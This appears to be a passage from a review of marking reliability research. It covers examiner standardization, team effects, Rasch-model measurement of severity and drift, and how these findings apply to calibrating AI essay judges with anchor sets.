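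| Questions | Accuracy after standardization | Added effect of the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 marks, practiced | Improved | Slight benefit |
| 4 marks, practiced | Worsened | Harmful for new examiners |
| Essays, practiced | Improved | New examiners improved more without it |
| 2 marks, not practiced | Improved | No clear benefit |
| 4 marks, not practiced | Improved | Very slight benefit |
| Essays, not practiced | Improved | Examiners improved more without it |

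Standardization helped on all but one question, and the improvement carried over to questions the examiners had not practiced. The meeting added little, even for beginners. However, these were factual essays with a prescriptive mark scheme, and examiners might need more discussion to mark an open-ended English essay.

The 4-mark question stands out because examiners' marks moved further from the reference marks after the team leader explained it. The same leader supplied the reference marks, so even an eccentric reading of the mark scheme should have brought examiners closer to them, provided the leader applied it consistently. The explanation probably did not match how the leader actually marked, though it may instead have been clear to the leader but misleading to everyone else. With one question and one leader, we can't tell which.

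An earlier Cambridge experiment suggests that meetings can help beginners with questions that are harder to mark. It compared experienced GCSE mathematics and physics examiners with graduates in those subjects who had never taught or examined. On questions that required more complex marking strategies, the graduates' accuracy improved much more after a meeting than the experienced examiners' did. The experiment had no graduates who trained another way, so written explanations might have worked just as well.

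### How much feedback is enough?

After standardization, team leaders comment on each examiner's first batch of marking. Sykes, Novaković and colleagues (2009), in *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, asked whether more rounds of feedback would help. They had 33 experienced examiners mark the same 100 answers to a GCSE English question worth 30 marks, in batches of 20 a day. Two principal examiners had agreed on the reference marks.

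The researchers divided the examiners into four groups. Two groups received "accuracy" feedback, a graph of how far their marks were from the reference marks. The other two received "consistency" feedback, which picked out answers they had marked more harshly or leniently than they usually did. Within each pair, one group received feedback once and the other three times.

| Batch | Who had feedback just before it | Average error (marks) |
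|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 2.55 |
| 2 | Nobody | 2.43 |
| 3 | Everyone | 2.02 |
| 4 | About half | 1.75 |
| 5 | About half | 1.88 |

Examiners' errors fell most after the first round of feedback. Neither the type of feedback nor the number of rounds made a detectable difference, and examiners who received no more feedback after the first round kept improving in batch 4.

Sykes and colleagues credit the first round with reducing errors, but every group received it, so there was no comparison group for that round. The examiners may simply have been getting used to the question, or the answers in batches 3 and 4 may have been easier to mark. There is firmer evidence that two additional rounds made no noticeable difference for experienced examiners over a few days.

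### The effect of the team

The experiments compared ways of training examiners but did not compare team leaders. The history experiment was too small to have team leaders, and in the psychology experiment one leader handled all the essays and another all the short answers. In a real exam, dozens of team leaders may explain the same mark scheme.

*Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) analyzes AQA's records from 22 A-level papers in 2003, covering 567 examiners in 110 teams. On each paper, the principal examiner gave a presentation to all the examiners, who then discussed marked scripts in teams of about five with their team leader.

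Afterward, examiners normally submitted ten scripts each, which gave 5,500 checks in total. Five were photocopied scripts that the principal examiner had already marked, and every examiner on a paper marked the same five. Each examiner chose the other five from his or her own pile, and the team leader re-marked them with the examiner's marks in view. AQA was therefore checking each examiner against two standards, the principal examiner's and the team leader's.

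Baird and colleagues measured each error as a percentage of the paper's maximum mark. The median error on papers that gave separate marks for separate elements of an answer, such as mathematics, was 1.4 percent against the principal examiner's marks but only 1.0 percent against the team leaders' marks. On papers that required one overall judgment, such as English literature, the medians were 2.7 and 2.0 percent.

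The researchers then divided up the variation in accuracy that remained after they had allowed for the type of mark scheme. (The percentages are rounded.)

| Source of variation | Checked against the principal examiner | Checked against the team leader |
|---|---|---|
| Question paper | 7% | 4% |
| Team | 16% | 8% |
| Examiner within the team | 6% | 12% |
| Script | 2% | Not separable |
| Everything else | 69% | 77% |

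Measured against the principal examiner's marks, accuracy varied more between teams than between examiners in the same team. By the researchers' estimates, 16 percent amounts to a substantial difference. On a paper that required an overall judgment, the median error would be about 4.6 percent of the maximum mark in a team one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 1.5 percent in a team one standard deviation more accurate. For individual examiners in an average team, the corresponding figures are 3.7 and 1.9 percent.

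Every team had seen the principal examiner's marks during training, so Baird and colleagues concluded that the discussion at each table must have had a powerful effect. That is the most natural explanation, but the records did not include the examiners' backgrounds. If AQA had tended to put inexperienced examiners together, some teams would have been less accurate whatever their leaders told them.

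When team leaders set the reference marks, the differences between teams shrank by about half. Suppose the principal examiner would give an essay 12 marks, but one team has learned from its leader to give such essays 15. An examiner on that team who gives it 15 matches the leader's standard but is three marks above the principal examiner's. If leaders check only their own teams, all the teams can look accurate while using different standards. The leaders probably also marked closer to the first mark because they had seen it.

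Differences between examiners within a team roughly doubled under the team leaders' checks, which is harder to explain. Baird and colleagues suggest that leaders were trying to tell strong examiners from weak ones. A leader might readily accept the marks of an examiner she trusted and look for faults in the work of one she didn't. Some examiners may also have looked more accurate because they sent in easier scripts, although the researchers thought examiners were too pressed for time to choose carefully.

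The correlation between examiners' accuracy on the two checks was also only 0.60, so a board would have worried about partly different people depending on which check it used. For teams, the correlation was 0.41. Each check used about five scripts per examiner, and almost no examiner was significantly more or less accurate than average on either.

For these results, Baird and colleagues analyzed the size of examiners' errors but not their direction. If every member of one team gave three marks too many, and the members of another were three marks too high as often as three marks too low, both teams' errors would average three marks in size. Averaging several examiners' marks would reduce the error in the second team but not in the first. The researchers describe the teams as having different scoring standards, which is plausible but goes a little beyond what they measured. They cite an earlier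 study of a high-school economics exam, by Hoskens and Wilson, in which one team was significantly more severe than the others.

### Ten markers in one team, or two in each of five

If teams do differ in severity, the markers on a panel should come from different teams. Suppose each mark contains an error with three independent parts: one that the whole team shares, one that belongs to the marker, and a residual that is new for each mark. If *T* teams with *M* markers each all mark the same script, the variance of their average mark is:

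team variance / *T* + marker variance / *TM* + residual variance / *TM*

When marks are averaged, the team variance is divided only by the number of teams, because members of a team share its error and adding more of them doesn't reduce it. If the variances were, for illustration, 4 for teams, 2 for markers and 8 for the residual, the average mark from one team of ten would have a variance of 4/1 + 2/10 + 8/10 = 5.0. With the same ten people in five teams of two, the variance would be 4/5 + 2/10 + 8/10 = 1.8.

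| Panel | Variance of the average mark |
|---|---|
| 1 marker | 14.0 |
| 10 markers from one team | 5.0 |
| 3 markers from three teams | 4.7 |
| 4 markers from four teams | 3.5 |
| 10 markers from five teams | 1.8 |
| 10 markers from ten teams | 1.4 |

With these numbers, three markers from different teams are slightly better than ten from the same team. Four from different teams are better than any number from one team, because the variance for a single team cannot fall below 4. The percentages from the AQA records cannot be used in this formula because they describe only the sizes of errors, and the formula requires signed errors. The formula also leaves out any mistake that all the teams inherit from the principal examiner.

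Few exams have the budget for ten markers per answer. But where a board already sends a student's answers to different examiners, it could choose examiners from different teams at almost no extra cost. No student's total would then depend entirely on one team leader's reading of the mark scheme.

### What acts as a team among AI judges

AI judges can share a source of error, much as human markers at the same table can. The most obvious source is the prompt, because a misleading sentence in it affects every judge that receives it. Another is a rewritten rubric. When a developer asks a model to expand a short rubric into detailed criteria, anything the model leaves out will be missing for every judge that uses the new version.

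Judges may also share a base model, the general-purpose model that developers adapt into a judge, or a teacher model, whose verdicts the judges were trained on. A teacher model is probably the closest equivalent to a team leader, because it passes on a standard through marked examples, as most of the senior examiners in Elliott's meetings did.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that judges inherit errors. Skywork-Reward V2 reproduced most of the wrong labels in Land and Bikel's audit and may have learned them from its training data. Judges that a developer might regard as separate can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median verdict of three language models repeated most of another judge's confident errors. Neither result shows for certain where the errors came from. Those shared by the three models could have come from similar training data or from the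 rubric.

To find the source, a developer could imitate the AQA photocopies and give every judge the same anchor set, a fixed set of answers with trusted marks. The developer would vary the prompt and the base model separately and record whether each error was too high or too low. Unlike an examiner, who sits at one table, a judge belongs to several "teams" at once. If every one of *P* prompts runs on every one of *B* base models, and the sources of error are independent, the variance of the average mark is:

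prompt variance / *P* + model variance / *B* + remaining variance / *PB*

Suppose these variances are 4, 2 and 8. Ten base models with one prompt then give a variance of 5.0, the same as ten examiners from one team, even though the ten models look diverse. Five models with two prompts also produce ten marks, but the variance falls to 3.2. If base models turned out to matter more than prompts, the developer should spend the money on more models instead.

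The AQA records also suggest caution about letting a meta-judge supply the reference marks. A meta-judge that uses the same rewritten rubric as the judge, and sees the judge's verdict, is like a team leader re-marking an examiner's scripts. It may approve errors that it and the judge both took from the rubric. Trusted marks for the anchor set should therefore come from people working from the original rubric.

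Developers should also test the examples in their prompts. Middle-of-band examples made English examiners more severe, and an AI judge might respond the same way. Developers can check this by running the judge on the anchor set with middle-of-band examples, then with borderline ones, and comparing the marks.

AI judges have no real counterpart to the professional community of examiners. Examiners bring years of teaching and marking to a meeting, and they can tell a principal examiner that the mark scheme doesn't work. In the consensual history meeting, their objections changed the scheme. Models can also discuss an answer, as in the panel system by Li and colleagues, but copies of one model have no separate experience to draw on.

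Dropping the group discussion may reduce accuracy only slightly, since the psychology examiners marked about as accurately with written explanations and a phone call as they did when a meeting was added. AlphaPlus suggests that a better reason for the social side of standardization is to keep teachers involved in marking. That reason doesn't apply to a model, but a developer still needs someone to notice when the rubric is wrong. A few subject teachers could mark a sample of real answers with the rubric before any judge uses it, and the developer could then rewrite the parts they argue about.

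## Severe and lenient markers, human and AI

Baird and colleagues measured the size of examiners' errors. Severity and leniency describe the direction of those errors. A severe examiner tends to mark low, and a lenient one tends to mark high. Other habits also distort scores. Halo is the influence of an overall impression on marks that should be separate. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of a medical examiner whose view of a student's communication affects the ratings for other skills. Central tendency, which *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) calls centrality, is overuse of the middle of the scale. A marker who gives nearly every essay between 10 and 14 out of 20 is too harsh on the best students and too generous to the weakest, although her average may be right.

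AI judges differ in severity much more than trained examiners do, and the statistics that developers usually report do not reveal it.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A low average mark can come from a harsh examiner or from weak students, so comparing averages is a poor way to measure severity. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, tries to separate the two:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

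The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an essay gets mark *k* rather than the mark just below it. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the essay
- δ, the difficulty of the question or criterion
- α, the severity of the marker
- τₖ, the threshold for mark *k*, or how hard that mark is to reach from the one below

Marker severity is measured in logits, and each extra logit divides the odds of the higher of any two adjacent marks, rather than the lower, by about 2.7.

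Suppose an essay has a quality of 1, the question has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds for marks 1 to 4 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A lenient marker has a severity of −0.5 and a severe one has +0.5. The lenient marker's log odds of giving the essay a 3 rather than a 2 are 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so a 3 is 2.7 times as likely as a 2. The severe marker's log odds are 1 − 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so a 2 and a 3 are equally likely. Repeating the calculation for every step gives the probability of each mark.

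| Mark | Lenient marker | Severe marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 2 | 15% | 36% |
| 3 | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 41% | 13% |
| Average mark | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Chance of 3 or more | 83% | 49% |

If the pass mark is 3, the essay will very probably pass with one marker and has an even chance with the other.

Researchers estimate examiners' severity from the marks they give. They can compare two examiners who never marked the same work if a chain of shared work connects them. For example, if A and B marked some of the same work, and so did B and C, the model can place A and C on one scale. But if two exam centers have no examiners or candidates in common, researchers cannot tell from the marks whether one center has harsher examiners or weaker candidates.

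The standard model gives each marker a single severity for all work and treats all markers as equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that equal consistency may be unrealistic. The assumption of a single severity is also doubtful, especially for AI judges.

### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation compares how far each mark is from that marker's own average, so it doesn't reflect differences in severity. Suppose one marker gives three essays 12, 15 and 18, and another gives them 8, 11 and 14. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 12, all three essays pass with the first marker and only one passes with the second. Meadows and Billington cite this limitation as a reason not to rely on correlations to measure marking reliability.

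Severity doesn't affect the order of students if one marker marks everybody. It matters when students get different markers, or when their marks have to clear a fixed boundary. If grades are 8 marks wide and students are spread evenly across them, a marker who is severe by 2 marks lowers the grade of about a quarter of her students. The effect is smaller when few students are close to a boundary. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* describes a medical exam in which correcting for examiners' severity moved some students far up or down the rankings but changed few pass/fail results.

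### How much human examiners differ

Doctors call severe examiners "hawks" and lenient ones "doves." A 1974 analysis of the clinical exam for membership of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians identified an early example of a hawk. According to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, 46.3 percent of this examiner's candidates passed, compared with 66.0 percent of the other candidates. Each candidate saw only two examiners, who agreed a mark between them, so one hawk had a lot of influence.

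The colleges later changed the exam so that ten examiners, working in pairs, assess each candidate. Both examiners in a pair watch the same encounter with a patient and mark it independently, which is a good design for measuring severity. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, fitted a Rasch model to the marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. Differences between examiners accounted for 12 percent of the variance that the model attributed to candidates, tasks and examiners, and those between candidates for 87 percent.

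Correcting for examiner severity would have changed the result for 4.1 percent of candidates. About 260 people who failed would have passed, and about 150 who passed would have failed. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* attributes the small effect partly to the number of examiners, which reduces the influence of any one severe or lenient examiner. McManus and colleagues suggest pairing severe examiners with lenient ones as an alternative to adjusting marks.

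*Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a test of medical students' communication skills in which differences in markers' severity accounted for 44 percent of the variation in scores, and students' ability for only about 10 percent.

Differences in severity are usually modest in school exams, where examiners mark written answers to a detailed mark scheme. In *Examiner Background and the Effect on Marking Reliability*, Pinot de Moira (2003) compared the marks of 356 AQA examiners with those of senior examiners who re-marked some of their scripts. The scripts came from 5,942 candidates across 21 A-level papers in seven subjects in summer 2002. Most examiners were within 2 percent of the senior examiner's mark, however good or bad the work was. The examiners' severity had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so two examiners chosen at random would typically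 differ by about 2 marks on a 100-mark paper. Errors that varied from script to script were larger, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points.

The true differences may have been greater if the senior examiners could see the first mark, as AQA's team leaders could in 2003.

Pinot de Moira found that none of the examiner characteristics she had data on, including sex, qualifications, current job and years with AQA, predicted severity. Examiners with longer service made slightly smaller errors, but this does not show that experience improves marking, because AQA keeps only the examiners who mark well.

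The work being marked had more effect on severity. Examiners were harsher on scripts from selective and independent schools, even though they were supposed to know a school only by its number. One principal examiner thought that when a school drills its students to write very similar answers, exasperated examiners may "start to punish the centre."

Studies of other exams also give inconsistent results on which markers are severe. McManus and colleagues found that more experienced examiners were more severe, whereas several studies of essay marking found them more lenient. Meadows and Billington describe a Japanese test for tour guides in which language teachers and people from the tourist industry were equally severe overall, but the teachers were harsher on grammar and vocabulary and the industry people on pronunciation.

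### Twelve AI judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) applied these methods to 12 AI judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The judges scored 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam that awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 were English essays on four tasks from the public ASAP collection, in which two trained markers had scored each essay independently. One judge did not score the English essays because its provider had withdrawn it. Otherwise every judge scored every essay, so simple averages were enough to compare their severity, and the Rasch model ranked the judges in the same order.

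On the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The other ten judges were also harsher than the human scores. Yet all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were between .47 and .56, and Sonnet 4.6's was slightly higher than Llama 3.3's. Comparing their correlations would not have revealed the 219-point gap between their average scores.

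The human scores came from online essay-correction services that do not identify their markers, so it is unclear how good a standard those scores are. This uncertainty affects how harsh the judges look compared with people, but not the 219-point gap between judges.

On the English essays, the two trained human markers' averages differed by no more than 1 percent of the scale on any task, while the judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33 percent. The gap between the extremes of 11 judges will naturally be larger than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as that implied by the two human markers. All 11 judges were harsher than the trained markers on all four tasks.

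That comparison could still exaggerate the difference, because the "first marker" in large testing programs is often a pool of people whose individual severities average out. If that was true of these essays, the gap between the two sets of human scores is a poor measure of how much individuals differ. Pinot de Moira measured individual examiners and found a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, about a quarter of the 6.4 percent for the AI judges on the Portuguese essays. The exams are different, and AQA's examiners had gone through standardization, while the AI judges received only a rubric. Even so, AI judges without standardization seem to vary several times as much as trained examiners.

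Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, and some predictions failed. One was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction reordered some judges, but no more than chance could explain. The test could detect only large changes, so smaller ones remain possible.

The panel had no models from OpenAI or Google. AI graders are not always harsh. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) found that a language model was more lenient than the human markers, while an older machine-learning system was stricter.

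### A result on halo that reversed

Scores on different criteria normally rise and fall together because good writers tend to be good at several things. To isolate halo, Sunkavalli measured how strongly the differences between the judges' actual scores and the Rasch model's predictions correlated across criteria. If a judge gives an essay too much credit for both its grammar and its argument, a general impression may be responsible.

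In the planned comparison, the average correlation was .26 for the AI judges and .15 for trained people. The difference narrowly met the standard for concluding that the AI judges showed more halo effect. But the AI figure came from the Portuguese essays, while the human figure came from English essays marked on different criteria.

When the judges scored two sets of English essays on the same criteria as the human markers, the result reversed, and the median judge had a smaller halo than the human markers. On one set, the median judge's halo was .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human markers. On the other, it was .37, compared with .53 and .59.

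The human markers' original scores were the same in both comparisons, but their halo estimates rose from 0–.26 to .36–.59 because the Rasch model now included the AI judges. An estimate this sensitive to the choice of comparison group is weak evidence either way. Sunkavalli considers the question open and acknowledges that a different initial result might not have prompted the second test.

The evidence on how to reduce halo is better. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each of the five criteria in a separate call, rather than all five in one call, and the median halo fell from .31 to .16.

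### Why repeated calls don't fix severity

Sunkavalli also split the variance of the Portuguese scores into its sources. Apart from real differences between essays and topics, the main ones were:

| Source | Variance | Reduced by repeating one judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | No |
| Judge's reaction to a particular topic | 245 | No |
| Judge's reaction to a particular essay | 3,471 | No |
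| Variation between repeated calls | 1,877 | Yes |

These figures show that calling the same judge repeatedly helps only a little. Suppose a developer picks one of these judges at random and compares its score for an essay with the average from a very large panel of similar judges. The typical difference is √(4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877), or about 98 points. Averaging three calls reduces it to 92, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 88.

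The twelve AI judges were consistent from call to call. Nine reached a reliability of .80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation between calls came from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it to zero removed 38 to 100 percent of that variation, depending on the judge, but hardly changed how severely the judges graded.

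The judges were consistent but less accurate than people. On three of the four English tasks, even the best judge was further from the human marks than the two trained markers were from each other.

### What anchor essays can correct

Severity is easier to correct with an anchor set of essays that humans have already scored. Sunkavalli calculated how far each judge's average on such a set was from the human average, then adjusted the judge's other scores by that amount. This reduced the judges' average error (root mean square) from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

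A simple formula explains why the improvement levels off so quickly. If a judge would have an error of σ after a perfect correction, estimating the correction from *n* anchors raises the error to:

σ × √(1 + 1/*n*)

With σ = 159, the formula gives 167, 162 and 160, the same as Sunkavalli's results. Ten anchors therefore provide most of the improvement possible with this kind of adjustment, and even a thousand would leave an error of about 159 points. The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, and the human markers may be responsible for some of it.

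A harsh judge can be accurate once its severity is corrected. Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 243 points, much of it because its marks were 189 points too low on average. Removing that severity would leave √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. Llama 3.3 had an error of 183 points and was only 30 points too generous, so the same calculation leaves about 181. After correction, Sonnet, the harshest judge, would be more accurate than Llama, whose average was close to the human average. Developers who can calibrate a judge should compare the errors that remain after calibration and not reject a judge just because it is severe.

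Calibration made pass/fail decisions much more accurate but did not make them safe. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays, judged against the human scores. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10 percent but raised the share wrongly passed from 1 percent to 16 percent, so about a quarter of all results were still wrong.

### Is one severity enough?

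Adding the same number of points to every score works well only if the judge is equally severe on every essay. On the Portuguese essays, the judges gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points less, which looks like central tendency. Some of this pattern would appear even if the judges had no such bias, because the essays with the highest human scores include some whose markers were too generous, and a second marker would probably score those lower.

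To get around this problem, Sunkavalli used the English essays, grouped them by one trained marker's scores, and compared the judges' scores with the other marker's. The judges still bunched their scores together on two of the four tasks. They did not on the third, and on the fourth they were relatively more generous to the better essays.

One remedy is to estimate a slope as well as an average difference, so the correction can change with the score. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this separately for each combination of judge and rubric, using 50 to 100 anchors. In Sunkavalli's test, a similar correction reduced the average error from 160 to 154 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

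Human markers' severity also changes with the quality of the work. Pinot de Moira found that examiners became slightly more lenient as candidates' grades rose, the opposite of central tendency. The examiners who were harshest on weak candidates showed the largest shift.

The type of task makes a larger difference for AI judges. Qwen3-32B was harsher than the trained markers by only 1 percent of the scale on one English task but by 32 percent on another. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, was about as harsh as the average judge in English. Rewording the rubric changed the judges' order of severity little in Portuguese but considerably in English. A newer version of the same model could be up to 133 points harsher than the older one.

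Language alone can affect severity. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave AI judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale and were higher for languages that are rarer on the web. The judges were usually over 90 percent accurate at picking the better of two answers in the same language, but this accuracy, like a correlation, doesn't measure severity. With one pass mark for all languages, pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points.

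A separate pass mark for each language would help with honest users, but Zhou and colleagues found that software often mistook Hindi text inside an English prompt for English. Applying the English pass mark to those prompts raised the share that passed from 50 to 75 percent.

A Rasch model can allow for such differences with an extra term for each combination of judge and type of work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with ratings of hate speech. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. A severe rater in this study is slow to see a comment as hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person.

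The models' severity varied a lot around that overall figure. They were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but most were less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for genocide than their general severity would predict. All of them were more likely to find hate in comments about Muslims, and most were less likely to find it in comments about gay people. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the models became significantly more severe.

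The models also agreed well with each other on the question about violence, although the thresholds (τ) for its five possible answers were in the wrong order. This suggests that the models were not treating the answers as five distinct steps, a problem that their agreement did not reveal.

Disagreements can remain after a statistical model has accounted for severity. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared people and 17 small language models as judges of 1,600 news summaries. They fitted separate Rasch models to the people's and the AI judges' ratings, then compared the sizes of the errors each left unexplained. The two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality correlated at .37, but the sizes of their unexplained errors correlated at only .15. The AI judges had the most trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source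 article, while people had the most trouble judging whether it was coherent. Reviewers who check only the answers that look difficult to them would therefore miss many of those that AI judges grade erratically.

Developers who have human marks for calibration should usually spread them across the types of work the judge will grade. Suppose a developer has 100 anchors and five types of essay. By Sunkavalli's figures, if the judge were equally severe on every type, a single correction based on all 100 anchors would leave an error of about 160 points, and five separate corrections with 20 anchors each would leave about 163. That 3-point difference is the worst case for separate corrections. They become more accurate than the single correction once the standard deviation of the judge's severity between types exceeds about 32 points, or 3 percent of the scale.

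## How marking standards drift over time

A correction for a marker's severity works only while that severity stays at its measured level. Drift is a change in a marker's severity or accuracy over time. It can happen within one sitting, over the two or three weeks of a marking period, or between one year's exam and the next. Human examiners drift on all three timescales, though usually only slightly on average. An AI judge doesn't get tired or forget its training, but its severity can change a lot overnight if the provider replaces it with a new version.

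### The influence of the previous essay

Within a sitting, the best-documented problem is the contrast effect, in which the quality of one essay affects the mark for the next. Meadows and Billington describe a 1975 experiment by Hales and Tokar in which student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Spear later found the same effect among practicing teachers marking real science reports, which she had expected them to judge more objectively. Two contrasting reports produced a larger bias than one.

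Standards may drift because markers compare each essay with earlier ones. Vaughan asked markers to talk into a tape recorder as they read, and they kept making these comparisons.

Hughes and colleagues spent several years trying to get rid of the effect. They gave markers detailed criteria, warned them about the problem, had them sort the essays into categories before grading, and supplied model essays, but the effect persisted. The evidence is mixed on whether it fades with time. In one of their experiments it tended to disappear after markers had read a number of essays, but in another it was just as strong when the contrasting essays came late in the pile.

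Contrast effects partly cancel out across a large exam, because some students' essays are marked after strong ones and others after weak ones. They cancel out less if the order isn't random. In 2005, AQA told its examiners to mark one school at a time, so they would often have marked an average student at a strong school after a strong script. Software that mixes answers from different schools should reduce this problem.

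The standard Rasch model can't represent a contrast effect, because it gives each marker one fixed severity. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* adds a term for the previous piece of work. In simplified form:

severity toward this essay = usual severity + φ × quality of the previous essay + remaining error

Each marker has a separate φ. A positive value means that a good essay makes the marker harsher on the next one. For example, if φ is 0.2, the marker is 0.4 logits harsher than usual after an essay with a quality of 2 logits, and 0.4 logits more lenient after one with a quality of −2. This difference of 0.8 logits is close to the one-logit difference that cut an essay's chance of passing from 83 to 49 percent in the earlier example.

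The model also allows for markers becoming better or worse at telling strong work from weak as they go along, which could reflect learning or fatigue. It was tested on people's ratings of smells, because the experimenters had recorded the order in which each person smelled them. An exam board would need to record the order in which each marker marked the scripts.

### Across the marking period

Senior examiners and exam board staff have long suspected that marking gets worse as time passes after training and the deadline approaches. *Marking consistency over time* (Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, 2002) gives a reason to distrust that impression. The people who check the marking are also short of time near the deadline, so they concentrate on the examiners who worry them most. The marking they check late will then look worse even if nobody's marking has deteriorated.

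Pinot de Moira and colleagues tested whether A-level examiners marked more severely as they worked through their scripts. The effect was so small that they advised against singling out late scripts for checking, and AQA took this into account in its sampling.

*Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked* (2009), a University of Bristol report for the National Assessment Agency, used data from England's 2008 national test of English writing for 14-year-olds to compare markers with a panel of experts in a series of checks. On the shorter of two writing tasks, experienced markers were 0.4 marks too harsh at the first check and new markers 0.9. By the fifth check, experienced markers had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark and new markers by half a mark, which brought both groups closer to the experts. Most of the other changes were too small to distinguish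 from chance.

The markers knew they were being checked and could lose the job, so their unchecked marking may have drifted differently. Averages can also hide changes in individuals. In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) found that new markers, experienced markers and team leaders changed in similar ways over time, but individual markers' accuracy varied significantly.

The strongest evidence that individual examiners drift is a study by Congdon and McQueen (2000), which Meadows and Billington summarize. Sixteen examiners marked students' writing over seven days, with two examiners for each piece. At the end, they re-marked scripts from the first day. Because the scripts were the same both times, any systematic change had to come from the examiners. Ten of the 16 were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. A board that estimated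 each examiner's severity once and adjusted all their marks by that amount would have made the wrong adjustment on some days. Sykes and colleagues similarly point out that if feedback changes how an examiner marks partway through, a single adjustment no longer fits all the scripts.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to control drift during marking. They estimated markers' severity in five successive periods and reported the results to the table leaders, who explained them to the markers. The markers moved toward the average, but Hoskens and Wilson could not show that the feedback was responsible. The comparison with markers who were supposed to get no feedback failed, they believed, because of contamination among the table leaders, some of whom presumably used what they had learned with those markers too.

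Estimates of markers' severity are also likely to move somewhat toward the average even if the markers themselves don't change. A marker who looks extremely harsh in the first period may be only fairly harsh, but have been measured on scripts that happened to make her look harsher. Her next estimate will probably be less extreme.

Feedback can also make marking less accurate. Meadows and Billington describe a study of A-level English marking in 2000 in which feedback from senior examiners did not change most examiners' later accuracy. A few who started out extremely harsh or lenient became less accurate, perhaps because they overcorrected. An earlier study found examiners who seemed lenient in early checks and severe in later ones.

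### Why the studies disagree

Some of the research on drift, which Meadows and Billington call contradictory, addressed different questions. Suppose that over a week, eight examiners become one mark harsher and eight become one mark more lenient. A researcher who tests whether examiners get harsher on average will find no change, while one who tests each examiner separately could find 16 changes. Pinot de Moira and colleagues mainly tested for an average change, and Congdon and McQueen tested for changes in individual examiners. Individual changes matter more to students, since usually only one examiner marks each of their answers.

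Statistical significance causes further confusion. If an examiner's errors have a standard deviation of 3 marks, the smallest change in severity that counts as significant depends heavily on how many scripts the researcher has from each day:

| Scripts per day | Smallest significant change (marks) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.4 |

With ten scripts a day, a researcher could easily miss a change that matters, and with 500 they could detect one that hardly affects anybody's grade. Ten of 16 examiners showed statistically significant changes, but that doesn't tell us how many students were affected.

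Meadows and Billington cite a 1990 study by Lunz and Stahl as evidence that most examiners are fairly consistent. On the next page, they cite it as evidence of instability, because severity changed significantly in two of its three exams, over marking periods of one to four days. Both descriptions may be fair, because an examiner can become noticeably less harsh and still be one of the harsher members of a team.

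The markers also differed between studies. Myford followed experts, theater enthusiasts and novices as they judged students' dramatic performances over a month. The enthusiasts' severity changed nearly twice as much as the experts', and the novices' changed nearly twice as much as the enthusiasts'. This is a reason to expect less drift from trained examiners with a detailed mark scheme.

Many of these studies measure each examiner's severity relative to the other examiners. If everyone became half a mark harsher, nobody's relative severity would change. Detecting such a shift requires comparing their marks with a fixed standard, such as old scripts with known marks.

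### From one year to the next

Markers can forget the standard over a year. Meadows and Billington describe a California study by White in which the same readers marked two essays twice, a year apart, on a six-point scale. Only 20 percent of the second marks matched the first, and 17 percent differed by at least three points. These differences are alarming on a six-point scale, but they were not all due to drift, because the readers would have given some different marks even after a week.

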